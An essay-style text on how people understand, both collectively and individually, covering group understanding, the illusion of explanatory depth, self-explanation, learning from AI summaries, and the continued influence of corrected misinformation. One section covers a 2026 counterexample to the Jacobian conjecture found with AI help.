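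In *Collective Understanding*, Delarivière compares a convincing case of group understanding with an unconvincing one and asks why the differences matter. On Delarivière's account, understanding consists in having the right abilities, so a group that understands something should be able to handle new cases, as Bob could with the ammonia molecule. This helps with the case of the clerks, because a good crew can deal with an unfamiliar fault, while the office can only process the forms it already has.

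Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, also thinks a group can understand something that none of its members understands. She defines understanding a phenomenon as reasonably endorsing an adequate and intelligible "epistemic mediator" that accounts for it, such as a theory, a map or a working model of the solar system. A mediator is adequate if a suitably prepared person can get accurate information from it, even if it is not literally true. Endorsing it means being committed to it as good enough for one's purposes, which is a weaker commitment than believing it.

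This makes group understanding easier to accept, because a research team can commit to a model and work with it whether or not the team has beliefs. But the team also has to understand the model, as Lilith's students had to understand the theory of climate change, which again raises the question of who grasps how the model's parts fit together.

### Must someone hold the parts together?

A sceptic will say that someone in the group has to put the parts together, and that this person is the one who understands. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that for a group to solve a problem, several people must bring about the solution, but there need not be any agent beyond them, even if none of them could have solved it alone. If Ludwig is right, the *Palau*'s safe return is no evidence that the crew as a group had a mind.

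An insurance company might want to know why a warehouse burned down. An electrician finds that a loose connection overheated. A chemist knows that a solvent stored beside it gives off a vapour that ignites at that temperature, and an engineer discovers that the sprinkler pump had failed. If the three reports are kept separate, nobody understands the fire, so the company needs a manager who reads them all and sees that the connection lit the vapour and the sprinklers could not put out the fire.

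The sceptic is right about the manager, but the manager knows only in outline how the parts fit together. If someone asks whether a different solvent would have burned, she has to ask the chemist. Together, the manager and the specialists can answer questions that none of them could answer alone, and in that sense the team understands the fire better than any of its members. Ludwig could accept this and add that it describes only what several people can do together. The remaining disagreement is about whether groups are agents, which makes little difference to someone who wants to learn about the fire. That person needs the parts to exist somewhere and someone to have connected them.

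D is in the manager's position in Hardwig's chain. D takes *n* and *o* on trust but sees for herself how they lead to *p*. Most scientists are probably in this position for most of their own subject.

### Feeling that one understands because others do

People who rely on a community may also overestimate how much of its understanding is theirs. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, told volunteers about invented natural phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system that produces helium rain. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not yet understand it. All the volunteers rated their own understanding of the phenomenon without receiving an explanation of it.

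The ratings were generally low, but they were higher when scientists were said to understand. The first experiment had 69 participants, according to Brown University (2016), and the four experiments together had nearly 700, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*. In the second experiment, the effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb concluded that people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from knowledge they could get from others. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan predicted and found the same effect in China, which they describe as a more collectivist society than the United States.

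A later replication suggests that the effect arises because expert ignorance lowers the ratings, not because expert understanding raises them. The original experiments could not distinguish these explanations because they had no group of volunteers who heard nothing about the scientists. *The Contagious Sense of Understanding Effect* reports three experiments, with a total of 1,080 participants, that added such a group. Volunteers who read that experts did not understand gave lower ratings than the others. Those who read that experts did understand gave about the same ratings as those who read nothing about experts. This pattern held for both invented scientific phenomena and policy proposals.

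So hearing that experts understand something does not seem to make people more confident. One explanation is that people normally assume some expert understands, and feel less sure of themselves when they learn that nobody does. Another is that they sensibly infer that whatever baffles scientists must be difficult. The secrecy experiment counts against the second explanation. A phenomenon scientists have explained in secret can't be beyond human understanding, yet the volunteers rated themselves no higher than when nobody had explained it.

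These ratings measure only how well people feel they understand. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo (2015) found in *Depth and deference* that people apply a stricter standard to others. In their first experiment, 142 adults read about a man, Richard. In one version, Richard has learned that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but cannot answer any further questions. Participants agreed more strongly that he "knows why" the orbit is odd than that he "understands why". When Richard had never heard of this explanation, they gave him little credit for either.

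This is the kind of test Hazlett said would be interesting, and it supports Hills's claim that ordinary people distinguish knowing why from understanding why. But the difference is a matter of degree. In the second experiment, 99 people followed a student who learned more each day about how an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. Ratings for both knowledge and understanding rose steadily, though understanding was rated somewhat lower.

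Wilkenfeld and colleagues think people use the word "understands" to pick out experts worth consulting. To test this, they described eight people, ranging from a near-beginner to the world's leading expert, who had each made an X appear on a computer screen by accident. The 65 participants rated each person's knowledge, his understanding, and how good he would be to consult about a technical computer problem. The consulting ratings correlated more strongly with understanding (0.74 on average) than with knowledge (0.68). When the question was simply how to make an X appear, understanding and knowledge predicted the consulting ratings equally well. A fourth experiment, with 47 people, found a larger gap for computer problems, with correlations of 0.72 for understanding and 0.62 for knowledge.

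The researchers excluded many people, mostly for reasons such as answering questions about the stories wrongly or failing to finish. In the first experiment they excluded 188, more than they kept. But the pattern recurred across different topics. It suggests that people credit someone with understanding when others could usefully ask him. Merely being able to ask an expert is not enough, since Richard could have asked a physicist.

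### A result that mathematicians could check before they understood it

The physicists Hardwig described lacked evidence for much of what they believed. In July 2026, mathematicians had the opposite problem. They could check a result completely and still not see why it was true.

The result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. It is about maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers, such as the coordinates of a point, into the same number of new ones. Mathematicians can calculate a number called the Jacobian determinant at each point. If it is not zero, the map is reversible near that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the whole map. A spiral ramp shows why this might fail even though the map is reversible near every point. Within a short stretch of the ramp, each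 point is above a different spot on the floor. But several levels of the ramp are above the same spot, so you can't tell from the spot which level someone is on.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's language model Claude Fable 5. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three new numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
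- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone who can do school algebra can check the three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also proved the whole result in a proof-checking program, in an entry dated 20 July titled *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts that several well-known mathematicians had published faulty proofs on the conjecture, so a result that could be checked this way was a welcome change.

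Nobody had to trust Alpöge or the language model, but the formulas gave no indication of why they worked. Terence Tao wrote in a blog post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), that the example looked like "a massive miracle". More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant could have been nonzero, but all of them vanished. So removing epistemic dependence does not by itself bring understanding. The mathematicians had better evidence than the boy in the house fire case, but at first they were almost as far from understanding.

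Tao's explanation, which builds on other people's geometric accounts, starts with multiplying polynomials. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be factored into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. So a map that multiplies the two polynomials sends three pairs to the same cubic.

The multiplication can still be reversed for small changes. If the linear factor is *t* − 1 and the cubic changes slightly, so that its roots are 1.01, 2 and 3, the linear factor is clearly now *t* − 1.01. This works as long as the linear factor and the quadratic have no root in common, and Tao imposes a condition that guarantees it. He then has to cut the set of allowed pairs down to a three-dimensional slice and show that the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. This is true for one kind of slice, and writing the multiplication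 in suitable coordinates gives Alpöge's formulas. Tao could verify this last step by calculation but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

His post also misstates the number of coefficients that had to vanish as 1,299, although the formula beside it comes to 1,329. A reader who follows the argument can correct this, and nothing else depends on it.

Other mathematicians supplied further parts. David Speyer explained the example through the tangent lines of a curve, and Gao (2026) develops this account in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so you can't tell from the point alone which tangent you are on. For the curve behind Alpöge's map, there are usually three such tangents. Gao used the idea to build new counterexamples in four and five dimensions, which, by the test of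 new cases, is good evidence of understanding. In August, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026), in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, proved a general theorem that explains the step Tao had found miraculous and shows exactly which slices work.

Here a community came to understand something, but the case differs from the physics experiment. Many people contributed to a set of explanations that one trained person can follow from beginning to end, which nobody could do with the two million photographs.

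AI also contributed more than the result itself. Andy Jiang posted the first geometric explanation a day after Alpöge's announcement, and van Dobben de Bruyn notes that Jiang found it with AI too. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot, and Gao had help from Claude Fable 5 with the proofs. DuVall (2026) argues in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* that language models cannot be members of a group that understands, because they cannot recognise that they depend on its other members. DuVall may be right about membership, but also concludes that giving language models any cognitive work is a misuse of them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what mathematicians gained from AI that July.

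### What experts owe to everyone else

Hardwig describes experts as people to whom others should defer. In *The social fabric of understanding*, Malfatti and Jäger (2020) say experts should also foster understanding in their communities. They draw this from Elgin's view that people understand a subject when their commitments about it fit together and stand up to reflection. An expert who only announces verdicts leaves others to work out how these fit with their other commitments, so Malfatti and Jäger think experts need epistemic empathy as much as teachers do.

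The task matters more when machines produce results faster than people can absorb them. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that human understanding is the product of mathematics and that theorems and proofs are its residue. This undervalues theorems, which engineers and other mathematicians can use without knowing why they are true. But it explains why so many people kept working on the counterexample after a computer had confirmed it.

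They also had to explain it more than once. Tao deliberately used little algebraic geometry, replacing some of its standard tools with estimates from his own field, analysis. Van Dobben de Bruyn's theorem answers a question Tao left open, but it is written for algebraic geometers, and many readers who can follow Tao's post would have to take it on trust.

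## What do people gain from reading an explanation?

A reader can follow Tao's post line by line and repeat its main steps the next day, yet have no idea how to build another counterexample. Psychologists who study reading have a theory of why this happens, and have run experiments on what people can do with an explanation after reading it.

### Three levels of comprehension

The theory is largely Walter Kintsch's. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate it with a school text about the heart. One passage explains that blood flows from the atria down into the ventricles through openings in the walls between them. These openings are valves, which work like trapdoors and let blood through in one direction only. A reader can take in this passage at three levels:

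1. **The wording.** She recognises the words and works out the grammar. According to Graesser and Zwaan, people mostly keep the exact wording of only the latest clause.
2. **The network of statements, or "textbase".** She turns the words into statements, such as that blood flows into the ventricles and that the walls have openings. She then links them, for example by seeing that the openings explain the flow.
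3. **The situation model.** She pictures the heart itself, with two halves, an atrium above a ventricle in each half, and a valve between them. The passage doesn't describe this layout, so she has to supply it from memory or from earlier in the text.

Kintsch and Teun van Dijk introduced the third level in 1983. In a passage Gernsbacher quotes, they describe it as a representation of "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about. Kintsch and Rawson think a reader who stops at the second level does not really understand the text. She might recite it and say correctly that it is about valves, but she could not work out what would happen if a valve leaked.

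This is why recall questions mainly test the textbase. If a teacher asks what the openings are called, the answer is a statement the reader has stored. But the passage doesn't explain what a leaking valve would do, so to answer a question about that, the reader has to picture blood flowing back into the atrium. Psychologists test the situation model with transfer problems, which require people to apply what they have learned to a new case. The two kinds of question don't perfectly separate the textbase from the situation model, since a reader with a good model of the heart may fail a transfer problem because she lacks some other fact.

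The theory also suggests how Alice and Bob, the two pupils who read the same chemistry textbook, may have differed. Both remembered the statement that ammonia's shape makes it polar, but perhaps only Bob pictured the molecule and the pulls on its electrons.

Building a situation model often takes no noticeable effort. When people read that a turtle sat on a log and a fish swam under the log, they see at once that the turtle was above the fish. This fits the view that understanding need not be an achievement. But Kintsch and Rawson think it is this easy only when the subject is familiar. Someone reading about a new subject has to search her memory deliberately for anything relevant, or what she reads will stay "inert", unconnected to the rest of her knowledge. She also has to keep two ideas in mind at once to connect them, and short-term memory holds only about four items.

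### Explaining a text to oneself

If readers have to build the model themselves, they should understand more when someone prompts them to work at it. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* with 24 eighth-grade pupils, who read 101 sentences about blood circulation from a popular biology textbook. The researchers asked 14 of the pupils to explain each sentence to themselves after reading it. At 22 points, they also asked these pupils what a part of the system, such as the atrium, was for. The other ten read the text twice without prompts.

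Before and after reading, the pupils answered questions of four kinds:

- **Stated in the text.** What does hemoglobin transport?
- **Combining sentences.** Besides valves, what keeps blood moving up towards the heart against gravity? (Muscles squeeze the veins that pass through them.)
- **Going beyond the text.** Why would a hole in the septum, the wall that divides the heart, make the distribution of oxygen less efficient?
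- **Health.** How can a snake bite on the ankle kill someone quickly if the venom paralyses muscles?

The researchers also reconstructed each pupil's mental model of the circulation from what the pupil said and drew. Half the pupils began with a single-loop model, in which blood goes from the heart to the body and back. The correct model has a second loop through the lungs.

| | Prompted to explain | Read twice |
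|---|---|---|
| Gain on all questions | 32 points | 22 points |
| Gain on the two hardest kinds | 22.6 points | 12.5 points |
| Reached the most accurate model | 8 of 14 | 2 of 9 |
| Average study time | 2 h 5 min | 1 h 6 min |

The gains are in percentage points, and the third row leaves out a pupil in the second group who had the correct model from the start. The prompted pupils' advantage remained after the researchers accounted for scores on a standard achievement test. But these pupils spent almost twice as long on the text, which could explain part of the difference. The extra questions about what each part was for may also have helped, because many of the hardest test questions depended on knowing this.

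A comparison within the prompted group is more revealing. The textbook stated the functions of 11 of the 22 parts and left readers to infer the rest. The four pupils who explained most and the four who explained least did equally well on the stated functions. Of the 11 unstated functions, those who explained most inferred 10.5 on average, and those who explained least inferred 7.8. All four pupils who explained most reached the correct model of the circulation, but only one of the four who explained least did. These groups are tiny, and pupils who explain a lot may differ in other ways. Still, Kintsch's theory predicts this result, since a pupil can get a stated function from the textbase but has to work out an unstated one.

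Chi and colleagues think that explaining helps partly because it proceeds in small steps, so a pupil can notice where a sentence conflicts with what he already believes. They contrast this with a student in Marlene Scardamalia's work who learned a textbook's explanation without giving up his own. After reading about blood clots, he was asked how a cut heals, and he answered that platelets form a scab, which protects the skin. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals.

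Later studies confirm that self-explanation helps. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Bisra and colleagues combined the results of 69 comparisons. On average, people prompted to explain the material to themselves scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who were not. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) reports that, among these comparisons, the average advantage was 0.79 in the 14 where people studied a text. It was 0.72 in the 16 where the self-explainers took longer, and 0.41 in the five where both groups took the same time. Extra time may therefore account for some of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

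In the meta-analysis, self-explainers did better than people who received no additional explanation by 0.67, but better than people who received a ready-made one by only 0.35. People therefore seem to gain something from a ready-made explanation, such as a teacher's, but more from having to produce one themselves. However, these averages come from different studies, and only six studies compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

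One result fits Kintsch's theory less well. If explaining mainly improves the situation model, it should help more with transfer than with recall, but the average advantages were almost the same, at 0.53 for transfer and 0.50 for recall. Only six comparisons measured recall, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Gaps that help and gaps that hurt

Chi and colleagues doubt that a writer could spare readers this work by stating every connection, because even a simple account of the heart involves so many relations between its parts that the text would become "ridiculously long". Stating them all may not always be desirable either. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara and colleagues (1996) compared versions of science texts that differed in coherence, or how clearly they showed the connections between their statements.

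In the first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. They then recalled it, answered written questions and sorted key words from it into groups. They did better with the versions that had a clearer overall structure and explained more.

The second experiment used four versions of a text, which varied the links between neighbouring sentences separately from the links to the overall topic. This time the researchers also considered how much readers already knew. Readers who knew little about the subject learned more from the most coherent version, but those who knew more understood it better from the least coherent one. That version helped them mainly on tasks that tested the situation model, such as problem solving and sorting, and not on recall. McNamara and colleagues concluded that gaps in the text had made knowledgeable readers work out the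 missing connections for themselves.

Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) suggests that textbook authors might leave out some words such as "therefore", so that students have to make the connection themselves. This is risky in an introductory textbook, because the omission helps only readers who can make the connection, and beginners may not be able to. For this reason, the article tells authors to consider what their readers already know.

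Background knowledge also affects what readers think is important. Kintsch and Rawson describe an experiment by Diana Dee-Lucas and Jill Larkin in which beginning and advanced physics students read texts that presented the same content either as a definition or as a fact. The beginners rated a sentence as more important when it was a definition. The advanced students' ratings did not depend on how the content was presented, presumably because they could judge the content itself.

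### Thinking that one has understood

A reader who wrongly thinks she has built a good model has no reason to keep working on it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people often make this mistake about everyday things, and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
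2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing how the item worked, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. Later researchers calculated from two of the original studies that ratings dropped by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). People overestimated themselves less when asked about film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. So they seem to misjudge their understanding of how things work more than much of their other knowledge.

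Psychologists disagree about the cause. Keil argues that people mistake a rough idea of what kind of thing is going on for a detailed one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that people also confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. If participants took the question this way, some of their high ratings were correct answers to an easier question. Rozenblit and Keil's training should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it.

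Education does not reliably protect people from overestimating their understanding either. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday ones, such as how WiFi works. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overestimated their understanding more for topics they thought they ought to understand. Their 2024 experiment, with 255 students, did not replicate this effect.

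Searching for explanations online can further inflate people's confidence. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments in which people who had searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own understanding. The effect held even when the other participants spent the same time on the same content, according to the abstract that Information Literacy (2015) quotes. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active than the other participants did when answering unrelated questions that the search could not have taught them about.

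*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the effect in four experiments. People who had searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who had read the same explanations without searching, so the content cannot account for the difference. So far, this effect has held up better than the one Sloman and Rabb reported for expert understanding.

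### Learning from AI answers

A chatbot searches for information and makes many of the connections for its users. Hila worried that people who can get reliable answers this way will have less reason to work things out themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that they will also become more prone to the illusion of explanatory depth, because they will mistake what they can easily look up for what they know.

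The largest test so far is Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Some learned about a topic from a language model's summary and others from ordinary web search. Melumad and Yun concluded that the summaries led to shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. They attribute this to the format, since people using a search engine have to open several pages, decide what matters and fit it together, while people reading a summary don't.

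The participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. They found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it (infoDOCKET, *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*, 2025). The work on illusions gives good reason to distrust participants' opinions of their own learning, so these ratings are better evidence.

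But someone who understands a subject well may still give careless advice about it, particularly if nothing depends on the advice. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and that people with a stake in the result might learn differently. Transfer problems would test understanding more directly.

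Separating readers by how much they already know would also help. A summary with every connection filled in resembles the most coherent texts in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, which helped beginners but were worse for readers with more knowledge. If AI summaries work the same way, they could be a good introduction to a subject but a poor way to learn more about it, and an average over all readers would hide this difference.

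A chatbot can do more than summarise, since users can ask it questions and tell it what puzzles them. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025) compared learning with a language model and learning with a search engine. People had richer exchanges with the language model but did not learn more overall. The study had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a small or moderate difference. The self-explanation experiments suggest that who does the explaining may matter more than how lively the exchange is. A chatbot could ask its users to explain each step, as Chi and colleagues asked their pupils to do.

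### What writers contribute and what readers contribute

Optimists can point to the pupils who read the textbook twice without being prompted to explain anything. They improved by 12.5 points on questions that the text did not answer directly. McNamara and colleagues' beginners are even better evidence, because they understood more when the writer stated the connections. It is hard to see why this would have helped if readers had to make every connection alone. On the liberal conception of transmission, the writers of these texts deserve some of the credit for their readers' understanding.

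Pessimists can reply that the beginners still had to build their own models, and that the experiments show how much understanding depends on doing so. Pupils who were prompted understood more than pupils who read the same text without prompts, and people who produced an explanation did better than those who received one. Since no text can state every connection, readers will always have to work some out themselves. This is a strong argument that no textbook, however good, could guarantee understanding.

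This evidence gives weaker support to the claim that understanding differs from knowledge. Self-explanation improved people's recall about as much as their ability to handle new cases, so readers who work at a text also remember more plain facts. A pessimist could answer that remembering a fact is different from coming to know it, since a person can learn something when told it and forget it by the evening. That is true, but understanding fades too, and most of these experiments tested both recall and understanding after people had finished studying.

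The experiments also leave open whether readers accepted what they had learned because they trusted the writer. Researchers could test this by telling participants afterwards that the writer was a fraud and seeing which conclusions they gave up.

The pupils in Chi and colleagues' study also got about a quarter of their own explanations wrong, yet this did not seem to harm their learning. One boy thought that blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. He was able to correct himself because he then read, in a textbook that was right, that blood returns to the heart first.

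## What happens when readers learn from texts that contain errors?

The boy who thought blood went straight from the lungs to the rest of the body could correct himself because his textbook was right. When a text is wrong, a reader has to catch the error using what she already knows. Psychologists have tested how well people do this by giving them texts with planted errors.

### Errors learned from stories

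In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories that mentioned facts about the real world, and soon afterwards tested their general knowledge. When a story contained an error, some people repeated it in their answers.

Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, found that stories containing errors misled people just as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't. Participants answered general-knowledge questions two weeks before they read the stories. Someone might answer that Edison invented the light bulb, read in a story that Franklin did, and then answer "Franklin" on the final test. This happened even when people had given their first answer with the highest level of confidence.

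In three experiments reported in *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) tried to make readers more careful. Warning students that the stories contained errors made no difference, and neither did giving them stories written for 12-year-olds, which should have left them more attention for checking. Students picked up fewer errors, though still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed one. *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge* reports that people who saw the stories more slowly repeated more of the errors, unless they had to mark whether each sentence contained one. According to *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, studying the correct answers shortly before reading the stories gave some protection, but recalling them from memory did not.

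These results do not fit well with Robert Audi's comparison of background beliefs to a trap door. Many of these readers had a belief that should have shut the door against the error, but they took in the error anyway. They could detect errors, but did so only when the task kept reminding them to look. They also had not decided to trust anyone, since a novelist does not vouch for every remark in a novel.

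One wrong answer about the light bulb does little harm to anyone's understanding of electricity, but an error can lead readers to further false conclusions. In the experiments of *Inferring facts from fiction*, readers drew conclusions by combining a statement in a story with a later one. They did this with false statements as well as true ones, and later gave the conclusions as answers. Repetition also makes errors more believable, because people find a repeated claim easier to process and take this as a sign that it is true. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* found this effect even among people who knew that the claim was false.

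### The warehouse fire

The stories never corrected their errors. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) studied what happens when a text corrects its own error, using fire reports that other researchers had written for an earlier experiment.

In their first experiment, 61 students read 13 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in a closet, and the police then report that the closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Later messages mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. One group then read a correction saying that the closet had been empty, and a second group did not. In a third group's version, the closet was empty from the start, and the paint and gas were on sale in a shop across the street.

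The students then answered ten questions that required them to draw conclusions, such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read no correction gave an average of 3.88 answers that fitted the paint and gas story. Those who had read the correction averaged 3.40, which was not significantly fewer. The third group averaged 1.13.

Of the students who read the correction, 80% could recall it, so they had not simply forgotten it. In the third group, 80% remembered what the shop sold but seldom used it to explain anything, so having paint and gas in mind was not enough to produce the effect. When the researchers asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of all the students blamed the paint and gas. Some students apparently no longer believed in this cause when questioned about it, but still used it to explain the smoke and the explosions.

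Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In a second experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether giving readers another cause would reduce it. Some students read that the closet had been empty and also that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums. The table gives the average number of answers or mentions per student.

| What the students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
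|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| The same correction, plus signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Closet empty from the start, plus signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The correction alone made almost no difference. When students also had arson as an alternative cause, they explained the fire much as if they had never read about the paint and gas. They still mentioned the paint or gas often, but the researchers' count included mentions in a recall test, where students may only have been repeating the messages.

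### Why a false cause is hard to remove

Johnson and Seifert propose that readers need the paint and gas to make sense of the story. Without them, readers know only of paper, envelopes and scissors in the warehouse, none of which would explain an explosion. Petrol would explain it, so readers who learn of the arson can stop relying on the paint and gas.

This matters for understanding in particular, because a cause is connected to everything it explains, whereas replacing "Franklin" with "Edison" changes only one belief. In terms of Malfatti's model, a reader given a bare retraction is told to remove one belief but learns nothing about the relations that connected it to others, so the smoke, the fumes and the explosions all become puzzling again. Readers seem to prefer a false explanation to none. Rich, Donovan and Rapp (2022), in *Cause typicality and the continued influence effect*, found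 that readers also relied more on a typical cause than on an unusual one, both before and after a correction.

The students may have been partly reasonable, though. Oily smoke and explosions are evidence that something like paint was in the building, and the police, who had been wrong about the closet once, could have been wrong again. The researchers counted any answer that mentioned oil or gas, so a student who suspected that someone had stored paint in another room would have seemed to ignore the correction. But the third group read about the same smoke and explosions and seldom thought of paint.

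Another possibility is that readers do update their picture of the event, but later fail to recall the correction when they need it. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested this in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. In their experiment, 435 people read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish in the river. One source accused a pharmaceutical company of dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. After each claim, participants answered nine questions, such as whether the water was dangerous to drink. Their answers were used to measure their situation model, or mental picture of the event. About 45 minutes later, they rated statements, including one that the company should take responsibility.

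People whose picture of the event still included the accusation after the retraction agreed with it more at the end (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation alone is weak evidence, because the two sets of questions asked about similar things. Stronger evidence comes from varying when participants learned whether a source was a journalist with a good record or a blogger who had misled people before. Those who learned this before reading the source's claim gave more weight to the journalist, but learning it just after answering the questions about their picture of the event made no difference to the final ratings. Participants who learned it late had still known it for most of an hour when they gave those ratings, so it should have helped them if the effect arose only when people tried to recall the two claims.

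Participants who did not yet know the accusation's source accepted it about as readily as those who thought it came from the good journalist. A reader who checks a source only after finishing the text may therefore be too late, at least if nothing prompts her to reconsider her conclusions.

### How large is the effect?

The original experiments were small and may have exaggerated the effect. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, closely repeated an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. Their 44 French-speaking participants divided points among possible answers to six questions. Those who read about the paint and gas and then read the correction gave 21.7 of their 60 points to answers involving paint and gas, compared with 15.8 for those who never read about either. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations,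 less than half the original 1.52, and with so few participants the true figure could be close to zero or above one.

In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) report two online experiments that showed no difference between readers who had seen the false report and readers who had not. However, the second group read a correction saying that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, which could itself have given them the idea. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, which reports three experiments, evidence on the effects of retracted claims about people, such as that a man had an affair with his best friend's wife, is also mixed.

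Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, false information still had a slight influence after it was corrected (*r* = −.05). Corrections were less effective when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when the correction came late. They were more effective when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from whoever had made the mistake.

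A dispute over science misinformation shows how easily such averages can mislead. In 2023, a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, trace this result to the way the meta-analysis pooled its data. It averaged measures of how far corrections reduced false belief, counted as positive, with measures of how much false belief remained, counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to judging a diet a failure because someone who wanted to lose ten pounds lost five, and the five lost and the five not lost average to zero. Analysed separately, the same data gave an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations for correction and 0.39 for persistence, though Simmons advises against citing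 even these averages because the studies differ so much.

In their reply to Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they pooled the figures because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They put the correction effect at 0.39 and deny having suggested that corrections do nothing. Simmons is right that the pooled average is a poor guide to whether corrections work. The two sides now agree on the main point, that corrections reduce belief in a false claim but usually don't eliminate it.

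### Refutation texts

Writers who expect readers to hold a particular mistaken belief can use a refutation text, which states the mistake, says that it is wrong, and gives the correct idea with evidence or a causal explanation. For example, it might say that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun, but that this can't be right because both hemispheres would then have summer at the same time. The real cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, which points each hemisphere towards the sun for part of the year. Like the arson report about the warehouse fire, this text replaces the false cause as well as removing it.

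In a 2022 meta-analysis of 44 comparisons with 3,869 learners, Schroeder and Kucera found that people who read refutation texts scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on average than those in comparison groups. Results vary between studies. According to *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students with mistaken ideas about the heart and circulation gained no significant advantage from a refutation text over those who read a standard text. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which refutation texts corrected practising teachers' misconceptions about education, but the benefit disappeared within a month and the texts did not change which methods the teachers intended to use. A short text may not be enough to correct a mistaken idea that someone relies on in their daily work.

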